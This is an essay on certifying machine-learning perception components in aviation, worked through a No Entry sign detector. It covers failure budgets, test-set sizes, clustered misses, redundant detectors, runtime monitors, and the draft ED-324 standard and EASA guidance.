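The budget comes from Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*, whose design Pai adapted. (The same group had already built the sign reader described in *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023).) The calculation has three steps:

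- An average flight lasts four hours, so one malfunction in 1,000 hours is 4 in 1,000 flights.
- The learned component may use a tenth of this, or 4 in 10,000 flights.
- An aircraft meets two No Entry signs per flight on average, which leaves 2 in 10,000 for each.

Pai gives the last figure per taxi operation, which in effect means one encounter with one sign.

Pai also corrects the earlier fault tree by Dmitriev and colleagues, which listed only needless alerts as malfunctions and treated a missing alert as if the whole function were out of service. An alert can be missing while every part of the system is running normally, and learned components usually fail this way.

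### From signs to images

The software has a little over a second to detect the sign and examines 12 images in that time. It confirms a sign if it has detected one in at least six images, not necessarily consecutive. The component therefore fails if it misses the sign in seven or more. Any output except a correct detection is a miss, including a box in the wrong place.

Suppose the model misses the sign in each image with probability *p*, independently of the other images. The number of misses then follows the binomial distribution, and the probability of failing to confirm the sign is

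Pr(failure) = Σ C(12, *i*) · *p*^*i* · (1 − *p*)^(12−*i*), summed from *i* = 7 to 12

Here C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the 12 images are missed. There are 792 ways to miss seven. If *p* is 0.1, each has probability 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, so exactly seven misses occur in about 4.7 of every 100,000 encounters. Adding the terms for eight to 12 misses brings the total to about 5 in 100,000.

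This is well within the target of 2 in 10,000. Raising *p* increases the total, which reaches the target when *p* is about 0.124. Pai takes this value as the maximum for the model's true miss rate and requires a rate of at most 0.1 in tests, to leave a margin. So a model that finds the sign in only 90% of images would be good enough, if its misses are independent.

Dmitriev and colleagues had calculated a much looser ceiling on the miss rate, 0.19, with five detections needed instead of six. They used the Poisson distribution, which approximates the binomial well when there are many trials and each miss is unlikely. Neither condition holds for 12 images and a miss rate of nearly one in five. Under the binomial formula, their figures give a failure probability of about 4 in 10,000, twice the target. Pai notes that they acknowledged the binomial would be more precise.

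Requiring fewer detections makes the model's task easier but also makes false alerts more likely. The table's last column assumes the model reports a non-existent sign in 5% of images, again independently.

| Detections needed in 12 images | Highest acceptable miss rate per image | Chance of a false alert in 12 images without a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.172 | 1.8 in 10,000 |
| 6 | 0.124 | 1.1 in 100,000 |
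| 7 | 0.083 | 5 in 10 million |

Pai's derivation covers only the middle column. It considers encounters with a real sign and assumes that nothing else in view could be mistaken for one. A model that reported a sign in every image would meet all the resulting requirements, but the crew would soon learn to ignore it. Pai acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic because the derivation leaves out false alarms, and plans to add them.

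Another requirement is stricter than necessary to meet the target. It limits the share of missed images in an encounter to 0.187, which is the average number of misses plus one standard deviation, divided by the 12 images. This allows at most two misses, but the alert still works with six. A model with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would exceed the limit in about 11% of encounters.

### From images to a test set

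Testers cannot observe the true miss rate. They can only measure a rate on a sample of images and work out how far it may be from the true one. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which says that with η independent samples, the probability that the two rates differ by more than ε is at most

δ = 2e^(−2ηε²)

Solving for the number of samples gives

η ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to 0.001. The top of the fraction is ln 2,000, or about 7.601, and the bottom is 2 × 0.012², or 0.000288. Dividing gives just over 26,392, so the test needs 26,393 images. If the model misses the sign in 10% of them, testers can be 99.9% confident that its true miss rate is at most 11.2%, which leaves the other half of the gap, up to 12.4%, as a safety margin.

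The choice of δ is less well founded than the rest. Pai matches it to the order of magnitude of the safety objective, but there is no particular reason for the two to match, because δ is the chance of a misleading test and the objective concerns how often the alert malfunctions.

The number of samples is also conservative, as Pai points out, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable case, a miss rate of one half. Results vary less from sample to sample when the rate is near 0.1. Approximating the binomial with a normal distribution would reduce the number to roughly 7,000 images. With either method, halving the tolerance quadruples the number needed.

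### When the misses come together

The 12 images in an encounter show the same sign in the same light, about a tenth of a second apart. If the sign is faded or the sun is behind it, the model may well miss it in all of them. At a miss rate of 0.1, the probability of failure could be anything between these extremes and beyond:

| How the misses occur | Probability of missing the sign altogether |
|---|---|
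| Independently in each image | 5 in 100,000 |
| In all 12 images or in none | 1 in 10 |

The second figure is 500 times the target, yet both models would get the same score on a test set of single images.

Even a small amount of clustering among misses can push the failure rate well above the target. Suppose one sign in 1,000 is so worn that the model never recognises it, and misses on the other signs are independent. The worn signs add only about 0.001 to the miss rate per image, but the model now fails in slightly more than one encounter in 1,000, about five times the target.

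Misses can also be harmless. The sign looks about a quarter larger in the last image than in the first because the aircraft is closer. A model that always missed the sign in the first six images and always found it in the last six would have a 50% miss rate but never fail. So meeting the 0.1 requirement is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for a safe alert.

Pai accepts that successive images are not independent, but replies that the binomial model serves only to set requirements. Testers must verify those requirements with realistic, dependent sequences of images, not with the model. This is a good answer as long as testers also check the original requirement of 2 failures in 10,000 encounters, because that check would reveal dependent misses.

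Pai also argues that random behaviour lies between perfect behaviour and consistent failure, and that requirements derived from it are therefore the tolerable worst case. This argument is less convincing, because among models with a miss rate of 0.1, one with random misses is far from the worst. A team that checked only the miss rate could build an alert that fails one time in ten.

*The missing link* (2021) describes the same problem in cars, where hazards can depend on sequences of errors but the perception component works on one frame at a time. It calls for a "linking expression" that uses the probabilities of error patterns in single frames to bound the probability of a dangerous sequence, and that may vary with the conditions. Pai's binomial formula is one such expression, but it holds only if misses are independent.

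In driving simulations, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that collisions depended much more on how long the car went without a detection than on the overall detection rate. A car with a low detection rate could still avoid a collision if these gaps were short enough.

An example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) shows how misleading it can be to assume that detection errors are independent. A car is approaching a stopped vehicle, and its tracking software drops the vehicle after the detector misses it in nine consecutive frames. Five more misses lead to a crash. If each frame had an independent one-in-ten chance of a miss, the probability of 14 misses in a row would be one in 100 trillion. That figure isn't credible, because a single patch of glare could easily last for 14 frames.

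### Testing whole encounters

Testers can avoid the question of dependence between images by counting encounters rather than images. If the component fails in a share *q* of encounters, the chance of *n* independent encounters without a failure is (1 − *q*)^*n*. For *q* = 0.0002, that chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 15,000. So 15,000 independent encounters without a failure would give 95% confidence that the component meets its target. If one failure occurred, the same confidence would require about 23,700 encounters.

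Testing the component on 15,000 encounters with signs is practical. At two signs per flight, it takes 7,500 flights, which 100 aircraft making three flights a day would complete in 25 days. The component could run in the background without alerting anyone, though somebody would have to determine where the signs were. The encounters would also need to be independent and typical of later use. Passing the same sign 15,000 times in good weather would provide very little evidence about other signs.

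Stricter targets soon make such a test impractical, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave for ordinary software. The table below keeps Pai's ratio, in which the probability allowed per encounter is a fifth of the target per flight hour, and the rule of six detections in 12 images.

| Severity | Target per flight hour | Allowed per encounter | Highest miss rate per image, if misses are independent | Failure-free encounters for 95% confidence |
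|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.124 | 15,000 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.06 | 1.5 million |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.03 | 150 million |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.016 | 15 billion |

Each row needs 100 times as many encounters as the one above, but the permitted miss rate only falls by about half. On this reasoning, a model that missed the sign in 1.6% of images would be good enough to prevent a catastrophe. That is hard to accept, and the independence assumption is responsible. At the catastrophic level, one unrecognisable sign in five billion encounters would use up the whole allowance. (Redundant systems could loosen the target for each component, but Pai's design has only one channel.)

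The aviation company Xwing had a similar target for a model that finds the runway during landing. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* sets the limit at one failure in 10,000 landing approaches. To estimate the failure rate, the team used an algorithm that selects simulated conditions to test, such as the distance and the angle of descent. The algorithm fits a simple map of where the model fails, then weights each region by how often those conditions occur.

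After 33 iterations the estimate was 5.8 failures in 1,000 approaches, 58 times the limit. The team had stopped early to illustrate what developers can do when a model misses its target. One option was to switch the detector on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where it would meet the limit according to the map. The mapping method needs far fewer tests than random sampling, but only because it relies on the map being right for conditions between the tested ones.

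The team never put real images from the same landing into both the training set and the test set. The test set had 3,488 images, but they came from only nine flights. Directly testing for a rate of one failure in 10,000 would require about 30,000 failure-free approaches.

### Could the training data provide the guarantee?

Developers usually have many more training images than test images, so it would help to use the training images as evidence too. A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse a model can be on new inputs than on its training data. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), EASA's guidance requires quantifiable bounds of this kind.

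Hoeffding's inequality does not provide one directly, because training chooses the model to do well on the sample. The simplest correction is to allow for every model that training could have produced. If there are *H* of them, the requirement becomes

η ≥ ln(2*H*/δ) / (2ε²)

A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, and the natural logarithm of this number is about 22 million. With Pai's values for ε and δ, developers would need about 77 billion training images. The original formula leaves out *H*, although Pai suggests that it can determine the size of the training set as well as the test set.

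Researchers have found much better bounds than this, for example by measuring the size of a network's weights instead of counting its possible settings. EASA commissioned a study of whether such bounds are good enough for aviation. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis carried out the two-year project, called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). EASA (2024) said the findings would support its rulemaking on AI.

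In *MLEAP Final Report*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues tested several bounds, first on small models and then on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. For moderately sized networks, the bounds could be precise enough to give some confidence that performance on the test data would persist. For deep networks, which include most modern perception models, they were inconclusive. On some measures based on the size of the weights, models with worse scores generalised better.

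The project advised supplementing bounds with statistical tests, simulations of different scenarios and analysis of the model's errors. Galibert and colleagues also asked what an accuracy of 95% means for the system, and how the errors in the remaining 5% are distributed. The distribution matters because, as Pai's example shows, the same miss rate can be safe or dangerous depending on where the misses fall.

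A more recent paper, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), reports bounds on the error rates of unmodified trained deep networks. "Non-vacuous" means only that a bound is below 100%. A bound of 40% would qualify, but it would be no use to someone who has to show an error rate of at most 12.4%.

For now, the evidence for a deep network's accuracy has to come mainly from data that its developers did not use for training. Those data often contain far fewer independent cases than images.

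### How much evidence a data set contains

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, calculated how much a single average can overstate the evidence. They trained a recent object detector on a large public collection of driving images and tested it on other images from the same collection, where it found 65% of the 24,650 people. They then divided the results by weather and light, much like the grid for wheelchair users, and estimated a separate rate for each combination.

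| Conditions | People in the test | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 25% |

Weighting the separate rates by how often each combination occurs gives the same 65% overall, but Herd and colleagues' measure of uncertainty is 21 times larger. This is because the weighted figure includes uncertainty about the rates in rare conditions and about how rare those conditions are. On their scale, the increase corresponds to having evidence from about 1,150 people instead of 24,650. For bicycles, cars and trucks, the uncertainty is 15 to 25 times larger.

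Even this may be too generous, because the method still treats every person within each combination as an independent trial. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that failures may cluster in conditions that the grid does not separate, such as dark clothing at night.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, examined the false detections that Pai leaves out. They used detectors that find cars in laser-scanner data, and limited the share of accepted detections that could be wrong. To stay within that limit, the system rejects any detection whose uncertainty is above a threshold. They chose a threshold in one condition, such as clear weather, and tested whether it still met the limit in another, such as rain.

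Whether the thresholds met their target limits depended on what counted as an independent case. Counting single frames, the data showed that some thresholds no longer met their limits at long distances, in rain, or with a different data set and detector. But frames from one continuous recording are not independent. Counting recordings instead, neither of the two well-known public data sets had enough to show that any limit was met, and no threshold clearly failed.

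A system can also meet this limit uselessly, by rejecting almost every detection. Thresholds that met the limit in a new condition rejected most of the correct detections, so the vehicle's planning software would never receive those detections of real cars. Patel and Jung therefore want developers to retest an accuracy target in each new condition, and to report both the share of correct detections that the system keeps and the number of independent recordings behind the result.

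## Can other parts of the system carry the burden of proof?

Nobody can run 15 billion failure-free encounters to show that a single sign detector is good enough for a catastrophic hazard. Engineers therefore try to lower the detector's reliability requirement by surrounding it with parts they can assure conventionally.

### A monitor and a simple fallback

In the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha, the machine is normally controlled by a complex component that nobody can fully verify. A simpler, verified monitor switches control to a verified fallback when the machine nears the edge of its safe range. Aviation engineers call this run-time assurance. The standards body ASTM International has a standard practice for it, F3269-21. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), F3269-21 and its predecessor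 were the first recommendations for certifying such systems. The same paper gives the example of automatic ground-collision avoidance, in which the complex component is a human pilot and the system takes over if the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

Suppose a learned controller is taxiing an aircraft at 30 knots towards a stop line whose position is on the airport map. The aircraft needs about 20 metres to brake and covers about 1.5 metres in a tenth of a second. Ten times a second, a monitor calculates where the aircraft would stop if braking began one step later. If that point is past the line, the monitor applies the brakes immediately, with about 21.5 metres left. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes this kind of monitor, which projects the path the aircraft would take under the fallback, in this case braking. Engineers can prove that the aircraft will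 stop in time without knowing anything about the learned controller, as long as the map, position and speed are correct and the brakes work as expected.

Without the map, the aircraft has to find a No Entry sign with its camera. If the learned detector misses the sign, it reports that there is no sign ahead. Such a report is physically possible and usually true, so the monitor can only discover the mistake by finding the sign some other way. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to deep networks. If engineers had a simple, verifiable detector that was just as good, they could use it instead of the network.

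Partial checks are possible. A monitor can reject a runway of an impossible size, or a pedestrian who jumps ten metres between two frames, but these checks mostly catch false or misplaced detections. Radar and laser sensors can find solid objects without recognising them. This would help a car avoid a person, although the software would still need to distinguish someone stepping off the kerb from a lamp post on a bend. Radar and laser sensors would do little to distinguish a No Entry sign from other signs.

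The fallback has to be safe as well. A taxiing aircraft can stop, and a landing aircraft can usually climb away and try again, but a car that stops in the fast lane creates a new hazard. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues note in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) that a monitor that simply disconnects a component is suitable only where losing the function is less serious than a wrong output.

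### Two detectors, with and without common errors

Engineers could instead add a second sign detector and alert the crew if either one finds the sign. Suppose each detector meets Pai's target for a minor hazard, failing in 2 of every 10,000 encounters. If they fail independently, both will fail in 4 of every 100 million. The target for a major hazard would be 2 in a million, so the pair would be 50 times better than necessary, and testing each detector would take only about 15,000 failure-free encounters.

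But some signs are covered in snow, and both detectors may miss those. If *p* is each detector's failure probability and *c* is the share of its failures that have a common cause, then

Pr(both fail) = *c* · *p* + ((1 − *c*) · *p*)²

With *p* = 0.0002, the results are:

| Share of failures in common | Probability that both fail | Compared with the limit for a major hazard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 in 100 million | 50 times better |
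| 1% | 2 in a million | About at the limit |
| 5% | 1 in 100,000 | 5 times too high |
| 20% | 4 in 100,000 | 20 times too high |

A third detector with the same common failures would hardly help, because it would reduce only the second term. Extra detectors also add false alerts. Requiring two detectors to agree would reduce false alerts, but the crew would get no alert if either detector missed the sign.

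The pair therefore needs a common share of no more than about 1%. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would have to observe about 300 failures of one detector without the other failing in any of the same encounters. At one failure in 5,000 encounters, that takes 1.5 million encounters, as many as testing the pair directly would take. Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion for ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, where they argue that at very high reliability, experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently.

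### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

The classic evidence is still Knight and Leveson's (1986) experiment with 27 versions of one program, described in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote the programs, which had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. In a million further tests, six of them never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time.

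If the programs had failed independently, more than one would have failed in about 126 of the million tests. The actual number was 1,255. Version 8 failed 323 times, and version 20, from the other university, failed in all the same tests. Some of the shared mistakes were simple. For example, more than one student remembered that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is zero, but forgot that the same is true at 180 degrees.

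Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misstating it. The programs were short and most of the students had little professional experience, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere. Knight and Leveson concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that they are useless. Their paper also describes railway signalling around Gothenburg, where two programs ran side by side and the signals turned red if the results differed. That design is sensible, but it cannot detect a mistake that both programs make.

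A model by Littlewood and Miller, described in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023), explains how this can happen without any contact between the teams. Each input *x* has a difficulty θ(*x*), the probability that a newly developed program will fail on it. For two programs developed separately by the same method,

Pr(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

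The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose 1% of images are so hard that half of all detectors fail on each one, and no detector ever fails on the rest. Each detector then fails on 0.5% of images and two detectors both fail on 0.25%, which is 100 times more often than if their failures were independent. Using two different methods helps if the images that are hard for one are easy for the other. This is the main argument for combining a camera with a different kind of sensor.

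### How often vision models fail together

Learned detectors share many errors. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran several networks on images from a driving simulator and counted missed objects and false detections. One network erred on 19.4% of objects, two networks both erred on 9.6%, and five networks all erred on 4.4%. If their errors were independent, five equally good networks would all err on only 0.03%.

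The benefit of a second network depended on which networks were paired. Two from the same family were both wrong on 15.6% of objects, while the best pair, which had different designs, were both wrong on 7.1%. Nagao and Machida also tested one network with five cameras mounted side by side, and it was wrong in all five views for 9.7% of objects. A second network was therefore about as useful as four more cameras. These figures hold only if the system always picks the right answer when any network has it, so a real voting system would do worse.

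Some images seem to be hard for nearly every design. In *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026), ten types of network classified the pixels of an image that records many wavelengths of light. All ten misclassified the same 1,779 pixels, almost all from two categories.

Different kinds of sensors should do better, because sun glare that blinds a camera does not affect a radar. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) compared a camera detector with one that uses lidar, a laser scanner, on a large public driving dataset. The last column below is the product of the two miss rates.

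| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything within 10 metres | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| Cars at all distances | 42.6% | 28.3% | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Pedestrians at all distances | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 29.4% |

The miss rates are high partly because the data include distant and hidden objects, and an object counts as missed if the detector puts it too far from its true position. Distance is a common cause of failure in both sensors, since both have difficulty detecting faraway objects. Within 10 metres, adding the camera cuts the lidar's misses to a third. This is worthwhile, but two-channel safety arguments usually depend on much larger improvements. The sensors also share some equipment. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes how software can freeze or delay the data before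 the system combines it.

The most recent general-purpose models make fewer errors, but they still repeat them. In *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), asking GPT-6.1 the same question again exposed only 4 of its 23 errors in a task that involved clicking on images. Asking a different model exposed 14 of them but also set aside more correct answers.

### Detecting images the network may get wrong

Another approach leaves the network unchanged and adds a monitor to recognise images on which the network is likely to fail. Dario and colleagues divide these monitors into three kinds and build one of each for a runway detector.

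| Kind of monitor | What the runway example checks |
|---|---|
| Operating conditions | The aircraft's position and attitude are within the approach described by the ODD |
| Unfamiliar inputs | The image's brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values and number of edges are in the range usual for the training images |
| Model behaviour | Values near the network's output are in the range seen when its detections were correct |

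Engineers can verify the monitor of operating conditions by conventional methods because it consists of explicit rules. The limits of the other two monitors come from data. The monitor of unfamiliar inputs also measures something slightly different from what matters for safety, because a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one.

In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) measured how much this difference matters. They used a detector that finds 64.3% of the people in a collection of everyday photographs. They set each monitor's threshold so that it would wrongly reject 5% of the everyday photographs in which the detector had found everyone. They then measured how many people the detector found in the images that each monitor accepted.

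| Monitor | People found in everyday photographs | People found in rain, snow or fog |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| Three standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs | 65.1% to 65.5% | 67.3% to 68.3% |
| A monitor trained on the detector's failures | 84.5% | 71.4% |

Rejecting images at random would leave the figure at 64.3%, so the standard methods were barely better than chance on everyday photographs. Most of the photographs in which the detector missed someone did not look unusual.

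The monitor trained on failures was much better. It compares the detector's internal values with those of a large general-purpose vision network and treats a mismatch as a warning. In the everyday photographs it accepted, the detector missed 15.5% of people, compared with 35.7% without the monitor. The improvement was much smaller in bad weather, where the share missed fell from 33.9% to 28.6%. Across six unfamiliar kinds of image, some of them unrelated to driving, such as cartoons and tattoos, the average share missed fell from 70.9% to 65.8%. This monitor is also a learned component, so it needs evidence of its own.

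Even a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about one false alarm every two seconds in a vehicle that processes ten images a second. The system would therefore have to wait for several warnings in a row before using its fallback, and in the meantime the vehicle might be heading towards someone the detector had missed.

### How much credit the standards give

When engineers divide a safety requirement between two sufficiently independent parts of a car, ISO 26262 limits how far each part's ASIL can fall. If ASIL A counts as 1, B as 2, C as 3, D as 4 and ordinary quality management (QM) as 0, the two parts' levels must add up to the original level, so D can become D and QM, C and A, or B and B. Each part must be able to meet the safety requirement on its own, and engineers must look for any single cause that could make both fail.

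A split into D and QM would place very few requirements on a learned detector, but the other part would then have to prevent the accident by itself, at ASIL D. For a pedestrian detector, engineers would again need a conventional way to find pedestrians. With a split into B and B, both parts could be learned, but each would still have to meet ASIL B. The measurements of common errors also make it hard to argue that the two parts are independent, at least when both are networks that use the same camera. The fact that the two levels add up to D is not evidence about the probability of failure.

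In industrial plants, the conventional part of the system can sometimes provide all the protection needed. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers conventional safety functions that protect people from equipment controlled by AI. For example, a light curtain can stop a robot whenever someone crosses a line on the factory floor, whatever the AI is doing. In the nuclear industry, according to *GURU*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects physics-based models in roles that are significant for safety.

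For aircraft, Fenn and colleagues describe a reduction of at most two assurance levels, so if the monitor, switch and fallback meet level A, the learned component can be at level C but no lower. Engineers can use this reduction only once in a design. They must also show that the learned component cannot cause the monitor to fail, and that the monitor correctly detects every failure of the learned component in all operating conditions. Fenn and colleagues doubt that this last condition is feasible for learned components. A monitor like Zimmermann's, which accepts images in which 15.5% of the people are undetected, falls far short of it.

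Level C may not be low enough, because Dmitriev and colleagues could fit a learned component only into level D. A two-level reduction would be more useful for a hazard that calls for level B, because it would bring the component down to D.

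## What do the new aviation rules require?

A draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE (ARP6983/ED-324) would cover learned components up to level C, one level above the level Dmitriev and colleagues reached under DO-178C. It would cover two of the three sign-reading products that Dmitriev's team imagined, the one that reads signs aloud and the one that brakes if the pilot ignores a warning, but not the third, which steers an aircraft with no pilot.

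### A layer between the system and the software

Developers currently go straight from ARP4754B, which covers aircraft and their systems, to DO-178C for software or DO-254 for electronic hardware. ED-324 leaves those documents unchanged but adds a layer between ARP4754B and the other two for learned components, called machine learning constituents. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the committee, defines a constituent as one or more models plus the data processing they need to run. For a sign detector, this would include the code that shrinks the camera's images to the network's input size and the code that removes duplicate boxes from its output. A constituent may span several pieces of software and hardware or be one part of a single program.

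The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) explains why existing documents leave a gap. In ordinary development, engineers derive each lower-level requirement themselves and show how it links to the level above. With a learned component, "those links are broken" because the lower-level requirements are the trained model itself, which may consist of thousands of weights that nobody can trace to the higher-level requirements. Only the links between the model and the code remain.

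The trained model therefore replaces low-level requirements only in part. Like them, it specifies exactly what programmers must build, but it doesn't show a reviewer, step by step, why the program will do what the system needs. Developers now have to support that conclusion with evidence about the data, the training and the model's performance in tests.

EASA calls this work learning assurance. According to the definition that Bezzecchi and colleagues reproduce, developers must show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". They must also show that the component meets its requirements at a specified level of performance, with sufficient generalisation and robustness. The first part of the definition closely follows the FAA's description of development assurance for ordinary systems. The errors it covers are largely human ones, such as mislabelling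 images. The definition also needs a level of performance because a model can still miss some signs after people have corrected all of those errors.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw development as a V. They refine requirements down the left side, from the whole aircraft to a single piece of software, then test up the right side, from the software to the system to the aircraft. ED-324 has two Vs side by side, forming a W. One V produces a trained model and checks it on the developers' own computers, and the other builds that model into the aircraft.

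The steps below follow Bezzecchi and colleagues' description of the draft. The examples are illustrative and use Pai's figures for the sign detector.

| Step | What developers do | Sign detector example |
|---|---|---|
| Component requirements | Write down what the component must do and how its parts fit together | Find No Entry signs from 85 metres away, and miss them in at most 10% of images |
| Data management | Set quality requirements, then collect, prepare and divide the data | Photograph signs at every distance and in all permitted weather, and keep test airports separate |
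| Model design | Build, train and tune the model | Train several networks, choose one and freeze its weights |
| Model verification | Check the data, the processing and the trained model against their requirements | Run 26,393 test images and count the misses |
| Implementation | Develop the software and hardware under DO-178C and DO-254 | Program the frozen network for the aircraft's computer |
| Integration | Check that the finished component performs as well as the trained model did | Run the test images again on the aircraft's computer |

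Developers also have to validate the component requirements, because a model built to the wrong detection distance could pass every later step.

The integration check is necessary because the aircraft's computer may not do exactly the same arithmetic as the one that trained the model. Suppose a weight is 0.0173 and, to save memory, the aircraft's version stores every weight as one of 255 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1. The nearest value is about 0.0157, so this weight shrinks by 9%. Most such changes do little harm, but together they might push the score for a faded sign from just above the detection threshold to just below it. The miss rate could rise from 9% to 11%, breaking Pai's limit, even if the programmers implemented the rounded weights perfectly and their code passed all its DO-178C tests.

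Bezzecchi and colleagues say that before starting the software and hardware work, developers must make sure the model will keep its performance when moved to the aircraft's architecture. Developers cannot confirm this by testing pieces of software and hardware separately, so they must make the final comparison once the pieces are working together. EASA asks developers to document every conversion of the model and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour. If developers later change the aircraft's computer, they must work out which evidence to produce again.

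The committee regards a model in service as software that is either correct and qualified or neither. It also equates safety in machine learning with meeting set performance thresholds. These positions are compatible if a single missed sign is not a fault and the model counts as correct while its miss rate stays within the limit. This would remove a problem that Salay and Czarnecki found in ISO 26262, which treats every failed test as serious. But safety would then depend heavily on choosing the right limit, because misses can cluster even when the average miss rate is within it.

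### Limits and delays

The first issue of ED-324 will cover only models that learn from labelled examples before entering service and do not change afterwards. Developers must still do the usual hazard analysis, and they cannot use the standard if that analysis places a learned component at level A or B. The committee has not agreed on any guidance for those levels, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. The draft applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic control ground systems, but it does not cover information security or human factors.

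Fenn and colleagues' two-level reduction could in principle still let a level C component contribute to a level A function. But EASA does not allow a lower level just because the learned component is a small part of a larger system.

Moving up from level D to level C also makes direct testing about 100 times longer. For ordinary software, a good development process takes the place of such testing. Pai expects regulators to also set a probability target for learned components, and if they do, a good process will not be enough by itself.

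The committee began work in 2019. Its first ballot on the draft at SAE ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more that August. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. The page lists the supporting information and the use cases as due in June 2027, so the first developers to follow the standard may have to work without them. A report on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, is listed for the same month.

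### EASA's concept papers and proposed rules

The W-shaped process comes from an earlier EASA project. In 2020 EASA and Daedalean, a Zurich start-up developing an autopilot, published a study called *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*. They worked out the process for one specific use, and EASA planned to generalise it. EASA's first concept paper on machine learning followed in 2021. EASA said the main challenge was to guarantee that a model trained on sampled data would perform adequately on data it had not seen (quoted in Aviation Today, 2021).

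Each concept paper has extended the guidance to systems that leave less to people. The table lists the levels as EASA (2026) describes them in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, with a rough guess at where Dmitriev's three products would fall.

| AI level | Role of the system | Likely example | EASA guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps people gather information or decide | Reads signs aloud | First concept paper, 2021 |
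| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Brakes if the pilot ignores a warning | Issue 2, March 2024 |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention | Steers an aircraft with no pilot | Proposed Issue 03, June 2026 |

The AI level depends on how much people can intervene, while the assurance level, from A to E, depends on how bad a failure would be. A display that helps a pilot find the runway in fog might be only AI Level 1 but still need a high assurance level, since the pilot might have no other way to notice a mistake in the display.

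Issue 2 has objectives for each stage of the W, including the requirement for quantifiable generalisation bounds, which the MLEAP project could not yet satisfy for deep networks. It also calls for records that connect each version of a model to its raw data and training runs. Developers who want to rely on the training software to produce a safe model must qualify that software, which means showing that it is trustworthy. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that EASA would prefer developers to rely on it as little as possible and concentrate on the frozen model. If a bug in the training software produces a bad model, good tests of the model should reveal the problem.

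EASA also asks for explanations for both engineers and users. An engineer might use a heat map, which marks the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer, while a pilot might only need a box around the sign. If nobody can fully understand a model's internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it calls "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical work if people cannot understand or track how they reach their outputs. It also wants regulators to hold AI to the same standards as any other aircraft system. Regulators who applied this position literally would have to reject most deep networks for perception, however well those networks performed. EASA's first concept paper had the more modest aim of opening the black box "as much as practicable".

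The concept papers are guidance, but in November 2025 EASA took the first step towards turning them into rules by publishing a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07. According to Unmanned Airspace, the proposal covers AI Levels 1 and 2 and includes AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA told Halldale that developers would have to define an operational domain, show that their data represent it, and keep monitoring performance in service. EASA will initially limit how critical a learned system can be and will not allow it to keep learning in use.

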